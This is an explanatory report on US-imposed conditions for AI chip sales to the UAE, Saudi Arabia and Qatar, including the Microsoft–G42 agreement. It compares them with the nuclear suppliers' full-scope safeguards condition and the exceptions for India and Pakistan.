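# Conditions on AI chip supply to the Gulf: the Microsoft–G42, US–UAE and US–Saudi deals

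## What the Gulf deals are and how supply can be made conditional

Since 2024 the United States government has let American companies sell advanced AI chips to buyers in the Gulf, subject to conditions. Most of the buyers so far are in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, with fewer in Qatar. The conditions vary by deal and include removing Chinese equipment from data centres, guarding the chips against resale, checking who the customers are, and investing in the United States. A condition of supply here means something a buyer must do or accept before a supplier will sell, and must keep doing to go on buying.

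The main deals are Microsoft's 2024 investment in the Emirati company G42, a framework that the US and UAE governments agreed to in May 2025, and US–Saudi arrangements from later that year. They matter beyond the chip trade because they are AI's closest equivalent to an older practice in the nuclear trade, where supplier governments sell only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear material.

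### Why chips give Washington a hold

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Training or running a large AI model consists mostly of these operations. US export rules identify such chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The main threshold for export controls is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, scores about 15,800, and the Blackwell chips that Gulf buyers now want score well above that.

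One chip is of little use for the largest models. By 2025, the biggest training runs had reached 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a single chip would need 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, to complete a run of that size. Thirty thousand of them would need a little over three months. The chips also have to be close together, because each works on a share of the problem and must swap results with the others after every step, and slow links leave expensive chips idle. Developers can split a run between sites, but only with very fast connections. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes a large number of chips, though these can be more spread out.

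Anyone with serious ambitions in AI has to buy chips in bulk and put them in a building with the power supply of a town, which is hard to do quietly. Nvidia agreed to deliver a first batch of 18,000 chips to the Saudi company Humain for a planned 500-megawatt site, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a survey of the Gulf deals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

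There are also few sellers. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, AMD is a distant second, and Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own clouds. All four are American. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips, but it relies on US software and equipment, which is enough to bring them under US law, as explained below. The US government can therefore refuse most large purchases anywhere or attach terms to them.

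How much this is worth depends on what else a buyer could get. When G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained in December 2023 why his company was dropping Chinese suppliers, one reason Fortune reported was that Chinese firms were "not leaders in this domain". Chavez thinks the opportunity to set conditions may be shrinking as China improves its own chips and expands its cloud companies abroad. If so, Gulf buyers may be less willing in a few years to accept the terms they accept today.

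### How an export licence works

An export licence is government permission for a particular export. The exporter applies for it, not the buyer. The exporter could be Nvidia, a server manufacturer, or a cloud company shipping machines to its own site abroad. The application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It lists the goods, the quantity, the destination and who will use them. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and can then approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions.

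Conditions on chip supply can be quite intrusive, as the US rules for selling certain chips to China show. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. It also requires the recipient to run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks, meaning checks on who its customers are, so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips over a network. Volume caps and customer screening also appear among the conditions in the Gulf.

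US export controls continue to apply to a chip after its first sale. Shipping it from one foreign country to another counts as a re-export, handing it over within one country counts as a transfer, and either can need its own licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, even if those goods never enter the United States. An AI chip sent from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Abu Dhabi therefore still needs US permission, and its owner cannot pass it to another local company that the licence does not cover.

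### How the Gulf came under licensing

BIS sorts countries into Country Groups, which determine how strictly it treats exports to them. Group A:5 is the most favoured and consists mostly of close allies. The D groups are restricted for different reasons: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 because its members, including China, are under a US arms embargo. A country can be in several groups.

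The first chip controls, in October 2022, were about China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) widened them to every destination in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, with effect from 17 November 2023. The Gulf came under AI chip licensing because the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were all in D:4, an old list about missiles. For such destinations the rule set a presumption of approval, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Even with that presumption, each sale now needed a licence, which gave officials in Washington the chance to ask for something in return.

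In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Buyers in the Gulf states still needed a licence for advanced AI chips, unlike buyers in Poland, because BIS went on enforcing the licence requirement for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS explained this in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

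The legal position remained unclear for another year and a half because the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations. Exporters asked whether the 2023 restriction on Chinese companies operating in third countries still applied, and in May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's client note *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). That same month BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, but kept the licence requirement for chip sales to Emirati buyers it had not approved by name. It made no such change for Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

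One large gap in the export rules remained until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network is not an export. So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent the same chip from a data centre abroad. To keep Chinese customers off machines in the Gulf, Washington had to rely mostly on licence conditions and contracts.

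The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap and finally struck out the Diffusion Rule. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", as US government documents now do under an executive order.) Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing a significant volume of computing to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s), at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is far too few chips to train a leading model. BIS also warned that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion.

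### The buyers

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company. Microsoft holds a minority stake and a board seat, but Chavez describes G42 as effectively under UAE control. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42's subsidiary Core42 provides cloud and AI services, and another subsidiary, Khazna, builds data centres. In July 2026, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

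MGX is a state-backed Abu Dhabi firm that G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala founded in 2024 to invest in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs it.

Humain is the Saudi counterpart of G42. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched it in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The fund now owns 51% and the state oil company Aramco owns 49%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Qatar's AI company, QAI, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, which launched it in December 2025.

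All of these companies are closely tied to their governments. A promise from G42 does not legally bind the UAE, but it is hard to imagine G42 keeping or breaking an important one without the government's knowledge.

These states bring mostly money and energy to a deal. MGX raised $49 billion for a single fund, though some of that came from investors in North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). The Gulf also has cheap gas, abundant sun and governments that can get power plants built quickly, while American developers are short of electricity.

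They have long been close to Washington. BIS says the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and has invested over $1 trillion in the United States. In 2024 Washington named it a Major Defense Partner. Some ties are more personal. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story.

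But the Gulf states also have close ties to China, one of the biggest buyers of their oil. In 2023 G42 had servers from the Chinese company Huawei, a business relationship with the genomics firm BGI and about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Fortune described a chicken-and-egg problem in which American reluctance to supply the UAE because of its Chinese ties had pushed the country to deepen them. Conditional supply addressed this by letting the United States sell chips while asking for the ties to be cut.

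### Havens, and four ways to bind one

Suppose a group of governments agreed to limit how powerful an AI model anyone may train, or to make developers open their data centres to inspectors. A developer who disliked the rules could try to move the work to a haven, meaning a country outside the agreement. A haven would need chips, electricity, money and a government that had not signed. The Gulf states have no chip industry but have everything else on that list, so they are possible havens whatever their governments intend.

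A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but a state that has joined no agreement on AI may still accept the same duties in exchange for chips. Those duties last only while the buyer needs the supplier, and so far no one has tried this approach for anything like a limit on training. Washington has mostly asked Gulf buyers to keep chips and computing power away from China.

The US government and American companies have used four instruments to impose such duties. A company contract binds the firms that sign it. Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between Microsoft and G42 is a company contract. A government framework, like the one between the US and the UAE, sets out what two governments intend to do and leaves most of the detail for later. An export licence permits a particular shipment, and a licence holder who ignores the conditions breaks US law. A list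 of approved buyers names those who may receive chips without a licence. The government vets buyers before adding them to the list and can threaten to remove them afterwards.

The instruments can be used together or separately. The Microsoft deal combined a contract with a licence. But for Humain's first projects with Amazon and Nvidia, Chavez could find only the ordinary export controls in October 2025, with no published security agreement between the companies and no US–Saudi framework.

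### Timeline

- **April 2024:** Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42, with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement attached.
- **September 2024:** The US government approves advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE.
- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **May 2025:** BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Saudi Arabia launches Humain, and the US and UAE announce their framework during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi.
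- **November 2025:** The US and Saudi Arabia agree an AI partnership, and the Commerce Department authorises chip sales to G42 and Humain.
- **December 2025:** Qatar launches QAI.
- **May 2026:** BIS confirms that Chinese-owned companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate.
- **July 2026:** BIS moves the UAE to Country Group A:5 and publishes a list of approved buyers there.
- **October 2026:** Humain adds 84 megawatts to its Nvidia deal, 50 of them for an unnamed US customer, as reported in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).
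- **November 2026:** Aramco completes its purchase of 49% of Humain. BIS brings remote access under licensing and formally removes the Diffusion Rule.

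## How nuclear suppliers made full safeguards a condition of sale

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their supplies peacefully, but it had never agreed to let international inspectors check. Its government said it had kept the promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

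The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) had come into force four years earlier. Its members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India had refused to join, so the treaty did not bind it. But India and other states outside the NPT still wanted reactors, fuel and equipment from abroad, so suppliers could set their own terms.

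### The first guidelines

Seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). By January 1978 the group had fifteen members, and each wrote to the IAEA that it would follow a common set of export guidelines. The IAEA circulated the letters and guidelines as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). One aim stated in the letters was to "remove safeguards and non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition". If only one supplier insisted on strict inspection, it would lose the sale to a laxer one without making anyone safer.

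The guidelines apply to a "trigger list" of goods, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment, whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. The buyer's government had to rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device, which closed the loophole India had used, and it had to protect the goods physically. Under paragraph 4, suppliers would transfer an item only when IAEA safeguards covered it. These safeguards were item-specific, meaning inspection was limited to the plant, equipment or material supplied.

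The 1978 guidelines went a little further for the most dangerous technology. A country that imported an enrichment plant, for instance, had to accept inspection of any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period. But the guidelines did not require inspection of plants built without any help from foreign suppliers.

Some members already wanted a stricter rule. Czechoslovakia and Poland wrote that they would sell only to countries whose whole nuclear activity was under IAEA safeguards, and the Soviet Union promised to keep pressing the others to adopt that principle. France and West Germany, whose reactor builders depended on exports, resisted it. This disagreement let Argentina avoid full safeguards when it sought a reactor and a heavy-water plant in 1979. Canada made safeguards on all of Argentina's nuclear activity a condition of its bid, but Argentina bought a more expensive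 reactor from West Germany and the heavy-water plant from Switzerland.

In March 1978, without waiting for other suppliers, the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of US nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. Full-scope safeguards mean inspection of all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. After a grace period of about two years, the condition applied even to contracts the United States had already signed.

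The act also tightened the terms of the cooperation agreements that a country needs before it can buy American reactors or fuel. They are called 123 agreements, after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter nuclear controls, counts nine conditions in that section, including full-scope safeguards. The United States can also demand its goods back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, and the partner needs US consent to pass the goods on or to enrich or reprocess the material. A president can waive a condition, but then Congress has to vote to approve the agreement.

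### What inspectors cover

IAEA safeguards are a form of accounting. A government declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and the operators keep records of what goes in and comes out. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and sample, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to detect in good time whether a "significant quantity" has gone missing. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

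The legal model for full-scope safeguards is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which the agency drew up for members of the NPT. Under such an agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. Source material is mainly natural uranium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

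Suppose a country outside the NPT has imported one power reactor. It has also built an enrichment plant to its own design and feeds it uranium from its own mines.

Under item-specific safeguards, inspectors follow the reactor, its imported fuel and the plutonium that forms in that fuel, including when the spent fuel goes to another plant. They have no right to enter a separate enrichment plant that uses the country's own uranium, so the country can enrich uranium for a bomb there without breaking its safeguards agreement. A bomb containing 25 kg of uranium-235 takes about 28 kg of uranium enriched to weapons grade (90%). Natural uranium contains 0.71% uranium-235, and if the plant leaves 0.3% in its waste, each kilogram of enriched uranium takes (90 − 0.3) / (0.71 − 0.3) = 219 kg of natural uranium, or about 6 tonnes for the bomb. A large power reactor needs fuel made from nearly 200 tonnes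 of natural uranium a year, so a supplier that sells the fuel as well as the reactor leaves the country's own uranium free for the enrichment plant.

With full-scope safeguards, the country has to declare the enrichment plant and the uranium in it, and inspectors check both. It may keep enriching uranium, because these safeguards do not prohibit any peaceful activity. But to make material for a bomb, it would now have to divert uranium from a plant that inspectors visit or build a secret plant, and both would break the agreement.

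Full-scope safeguards could still miss secret plants. Iraq was under them throughout the 1980s, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been running a large weapons programme at undeclared sites. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and undeclared sites where something looks wrong. According to the Arms Control Association, 144 states have ratified one.

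### Paragraph 4 since 1992

The Iraq case also revived the NSG, which had been dormant since the late 1970s. By October 1991 Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted full-scope safeguards as a national condition of supply, according to a document from British government files, *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023). Germany, which had by then come to support the condition, proposed adding it to the group's guidelines.

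The members agreed in Warsaw on 3 April 1992, and the IAEA published their decision as *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). A meeting in Lucerne the next year endorsed an amendment that put the condition into the guidelines themselves, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile of the group, NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, sets out. It is now paragraph 4 of Part 1. (Part 2 deals with goods that also have non-nuclear uses.) A supplier applying it works through these steps:

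1. **Is the buyer a non-nuclear-weapon state?** The NPT counts as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel are therefore non-nuclear-weapon states for this purpose, whatever they have in their arsenals.
2. **Are the goods on the trigger list?** If so, the condition applies to equipment, material and technology alike.
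3. **Does the buyer have the right agreement?** An agreement with the IAEA must already be in force that puts all the nuclear material in the buyer's peaceful programme under safeguards. A signature or a promise to negotiate is not enough, and plants the country has yet to build are included.
4. **If not, is safety at stake?** A supplier may still sell in exceptional cases, when it considers the transfer essential for the safe operation of an existing facility and safeguards apply to that facility. It should inform the other suppliers and, if appropriate, consult them.
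5. **Is there an earlier contract?** The condition does not apply to agreements that already existed on 3 April 1992. For a supplier that joined later, the cut-off is the date it joined. Item-specific safeguards still apply to these sales.

Suppliers may add conditions of their own as national policy.

The NSG guidelines are a political commitment, not a treaty. The group decides by consensus and has no court or inspectors. Each government tells the IAEA that it has decided to act on the guidelines, then carries them out through its own export licensing. A company that ships a reactor part without a licence breaks its country's law, but if a government issues a licence it should have refused, it breaks only the political commitment. The other members can then complain or stop following the guidelines themselves.

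### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

NPT members already had to accept full-scope IAEA safeguards, so the suppliers' condition mainly affected the few countries outside the treaty. Three of those, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, put all their nuclear material under inspection in the early 1990s, though the suppliers' condition may not have been the reason.

The timing fits that view poorly. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while the United States was refusing it fuel. It took them apart and joined the NPT in July 1991, nine months before the Warsaw decision. By then Cuban troops had left Angola, the Cold War was over and the government was preparing to give up white minority rule. If anything, the American cut-off had probably made South Africa more self-sufficient in enrichment.

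Argentina and Brazil both had enrichment plants that no inspector could visit. Argentina had justified its plant partly by citing the American refusal to supply enriched uranium. After civilians replaced the military governments in the 1980s, the two neighbours began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect the sites, and that December, also before the Warsaw meeting, they signed an agreement with the IAEA covering all their nuclear material.

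Supplier pressure had begun before Argentina and Brazil accepted full-scope safeguards, though. Germany was building a reactor in each country, and in 1990 it announced that it would require full-scope safeguards for new contracts and, after five years, for existing ones. The two countries' agreement with the IAEA did not enter into force until March 1994, when the NSG condition was in place and both had good reason to want access to the market. In November 1994, Argentina told the IAEA that it would follow the NSG guidelines as a supplier.

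The evidence suggests that the condition played a supporting part at most. Political change made these governments willing to accept full safeguards, and trade gave them a reason to complete the process.

 

India, Pakistan and Israel never accepted the condition. India preferred to keep its weapons programme even though it could not import uranium or mine enough of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity as a result.

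### Tarapur, Chashma and the exemption for India

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for thirty years to two American reactors at the Tarapur power station near Mumbai. The 1978 act conflicted with that contract because India would not accept full-scope safeguards. President Carter approved more fuel in 1980, and the Senate allowed the export by two votes. Two years later the United States arranged for France to take over the supply. France stopped after adopting the full-scope condition itself. China, which was not yet in the NSG, then supplied the fuel.

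Russia was a member when it agreed in 2000 to send fuel to Tarapur, and it invoked the safety exception. Nearly all the other members rejected this, since a reactor that is short of fuel can be shut down. Russia shipped the fuel anyway, and did so again in 2006. It was also building two large reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, which it defended by citing a 1988 Soviet agreement.

China relied on the exception for earlier contracts. It had agreed in 1991 to build one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and signed a contract for another in 2004, shortly before it joined the NSG. Other members accepted both. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a US think tank, says first Russia and then China tested the group's credibility with these exports.

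The largest exception to the rule began in 2005, when US President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade without full-scope safeguards. This required a change in US law and the consent of the NSG, which the group gave in September 2008. Members may now sell to India for use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, though the rest of India's nuclear programme remains outside them.

In return, India separated its civil plants from its military ones and promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were imported and would have been under safeguards anyway, so the promise added eight. India also agreed to sign an Additional Protocol weaker than the standard text, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, and follow the NSG's export guidelines.

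Supporters could argue that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and that thirty years of refusing to supply India had not changed its position. Critics replied that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons, as in the two-plant example above. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) thought approval was more or less inevitable once the United States, France and Russia all stood to gain, but it faulted the terms. The group's members could not agree publicly that a new Indian test would automatically end exports, or that sensitive technology was excluded. The United States has gained little commercially, and the Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since.

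Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. China still built two more reactors at Chashma, which began operating in 2016 and 2017, and argued that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States disagreed, but it was badly placed to insist because it had just obtained an exemption for its own partner. China has since built larger reactors near Karachi. All of these reactors have item-specific safeguards, the 1978 standard.

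### The UAE's agreement and Saudi Arabia's

The UAE has accepted conditions of this kind before. When it signed a 123 agreement with the United States in 2009, it already had full-scope safeguards as an NPT member. It went further by agreeing not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel (to extract plutonium) on its territory, and it wrote the ban into its own law. The agreement also included the Additional Protocol. American officials came to call this combination the "gold standard". The UAE then bought four South Korean reactors whose design uses American technology, and all four now run at Barakah, west of Abu Dhabi.

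The UAE did protect itself against a neighbour getting a better deal. Under an agreed minute attached to the text, the UAE's terms are to be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If another such state gets better terms, the UAE can ask Washington to consult on amending the agreement.

Saudi Arabia held out for better terms for more than a decade. It joined the NPT in 1988 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. But until 2024 it kept a protocol, meant for countries with almost no nuclear material, that suspended most inspections. It would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, the kingdom would "follow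 suit as soon as possible".

The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two energy ministers signed a 123 agreement in July 2026. It runs for 30 years and provides for American AP1000 reactors. A two-year joint study will look at enrichment in Saudi Arabia. If both governments then agree in writing, enrichment could follow, at first up to 5% uranium-235 and later perhaps up to 20%. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

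The US–Saudi agreement uses a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out if its board approves. Inspectors could visit sites of US–Saudi cooperation with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites, or to centrifuge research that uses no uranium. In effect, the bilateral agreement adds item-specific inspections to the ordinary full-scope safeguards agreement.

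Paragraph 4 is therefore no obstacle to selling Saudi Arabia a reactor, but the rules for enrichment technology are different. In 2011 the NSG agreed that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement. That alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which had a joint inspection agency but no Additional Protocol. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, describes the guidelines as a compromise between states eager to stop the technology spreading and states that feared discrimination. Saudi Arabia has no such regional arrangement, and the administration's unclassified assessment for Congress does not address this discrepancy with the guidelines.

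Defenders of the deal argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the kingdom with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association doubts this, because neither has sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology and Russia prefers to sell fuel along with its reactors. Their record supports that doubt, but it is weaker evidence of what either country would do once the United States had set the precedent.

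The agreement went to Congress in August and takes effect after a 90-day review unless Congress blocks it. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey expected a vote on their resolution of disapproval in the first days of December, but it was unlikely to pass both chambers, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement is likely to come into force later that month. President Trump has said that it also depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could still attach conditions to exports.

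The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* raises the question of whether the Emiratis might now seek a similar relaxation. The equal-terms clause gives them grounds to ask, but it requires the United States only to consult. The UAE would still have to negotiate any right to enrich uranium and then repeal its own ban.

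## Binding a company: Microsoft's investment in G42

In the summer of 2023, American officials who wanted to break G42's ties to China asked for promises from the company itself, whereas nuclear suppliers put their conditions to governments. Bartenstein, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) reported for Bloomberg in *G42 Made Secret Pact with US to Divest from China Before Microsoft Deal* that BIS led the talks with the backing of the White House's National Security Council, and that BIS officials told G42's executives to choose between the United States and China.

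US intelligence agencies had written several classified assessments of G42's relationship with China. Officials feared that G42 could give Beijing access to advanced American AI, and to Americans' genetic data through donated Covid tests, according to Fortune. The Emirates' conduct was also a concern. Several G42 executives, including chief executive Peng Xiao, had links to DarkMatter, an Emirati hacking firm that employed former spies, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* (2024).

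The only account of what G42 and BIS agreed in 2023 comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. They said that G42 would cut back its presence in China or face possible punishment, and that in return it would keep its access to American AI technology, including Nvidia chips. A G42 spokesman denied that US officials had threatened sanctions. Any such threat would have been awkward to carry out, because State Department officials and others had warned that blacklisting G42 would be catastrophic for relations with the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, and the Emirati ambassador took part in the talks, but the promise was reportedly made by G42 rather than the UAE government.

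G42 gave up its stakes in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware makers, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023, a company representative later said. In December Xiao announced that G42 would phase out Huawei equipment. In February 2024 G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42XFund, said it had sold all its investments in China.

But the Chinese holdings stayed under Sheikh Tahnoon's oversight. Bloomberg (2024) reported that July that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm he also oversees, was taking over management of the fund. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (2025), written for the Washington think tank CSIS after a research visit to the country, concludes that this looks more like a reorganisation than a true divestment. A small passive stake in ByteDance would be of little use for smuggling chips, so the transfer probably did little direct harm. But it shows how easily someone who oversees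 several companies can satisfy a condition that names only one of them, by moving assets to another.

### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. The companies did not disclose the exact size of the stake (Al-Monitor, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies would support a $1 billion fund to train developers.

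Much of the money would come back to Microsoft through G42's use of Azure, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024). G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that they had wanted a partnership and had not been looking for capital. Both companies said Microsoft's leaders became keener on investing when they saw G42's plan for a huge data centre in Kenya and the chance to sell cloud services across Africa. If the executives' account is right, G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers for access to American technology, which it valued more than the $1.5 billion.

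The deal had two phases. In the first, G42 could use and resell computing power from a Microsoft data centre in the UAE. The second, which the companies had yet to negotiate, might give G42 advanced chips and model weights, the numbers that define a trained AI model and let whoever holds them run it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the April agreement authorised no transfer of chips or models. That was accurate for the first phase, but a month later Smith confirmed that the second could include both.

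### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the companies have described but not published. *Microsoft's $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE* (November 2025) gives Microsoft's fullest description. It calls the agreement a binding framework between two private companies, drawn up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Both companies must meet or exceed US standards for controlling exports and technology transfers, checking customers, protecting data, computer systems and buildings, and "responsible AI". The last term is vague, and Microsoft does not say what it requires of G42. Microsoft says it also consulted members of both parties in Congress and changed the text in response.

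*Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (Nellis, 2024) reports more detail from Reuters interviews with executives. G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. It also has to follow US regulations as they change. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London.

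The New York Times reported other terms without saying who had described them. Under these terms, G42 would stop using Huawei telecoms equipment. It would ask permission before sharing technology with other governments or militaries and would not use it for surveillance. Microsoft could audit how G42 used the technology.

Arbitration is a private trial before a tribunal that both sides have agreed to accept. More than 170 countries, including the UAE, have signed a convention under which their courts enforce arbitration awards made in other member countries, such as the UK. If Microsoft won in London, it could therefore have G42's assets seized in many countries without first suing in Abu Dhabi, where G42's chairman is the president's brother.

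If the contract sets a financial penalty in advance, Microsoft can also claim it without proving a loss, as it would have to for ordinary damages. Suppose G42 let a Chinese laboratory train a model on Microsoft's machines and the laboratory paid the normal price. The harm to US security might be large, but Microsoft would struggle to show that it had lost any money. Neither company has disclosed the size of any penalty, so it is impossible to judge whether it would deter a company with the UAE's wealth behind it. Nor have they said how often Microsoft audits G42, whether it must report a breach to the US government, or whether the two companies can change the terms without asking either government.

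According to Nellis, the agreement required each company to give security assurances to its own government, and in 2024 there was no agreement between the governments themselves on transfers of sensitive technology. Breaking such an assurance may be politically embarrassing, but nothing public indicates that the United States could take G42 to arbitration over it. The agreement's name makes it easy to misunderstand who can enforce it. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), for example, describes an agreement with the US and UAE governments.

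American officials were also vague about their part in the deal. The New York Times reported that the Biden administration had largely orchestrated it, and Raimondo had travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security. But a senior official told Politico that the White House "does not vet the contractual terms of particular transactions", and the Commerce Department said its authority over the deal was limited to export controls. In the same article, *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024), a Republican congressional aide complained that Commerce had called the deal entirely commercial while Microsoft had called it Raimondo's idea. Both could be true, since Raimondo could encourage the deal without having the power to enforce the contract.

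### Taking out Huawei

The best-known condition is the removal of Huawei equipment. Xiao said in December 2023 that this meant servers and data-centre networking gear, according to Firstpost. Later press accounts of the Microsoft deal refer more broadly to telecoms equipment and Chinese gear. Neither company has published an inventory or a deadline. Xiao had already promised the removal four months before the deal, and the contract let Microsoft check that G42 kept the promise and penalise it if it did not.

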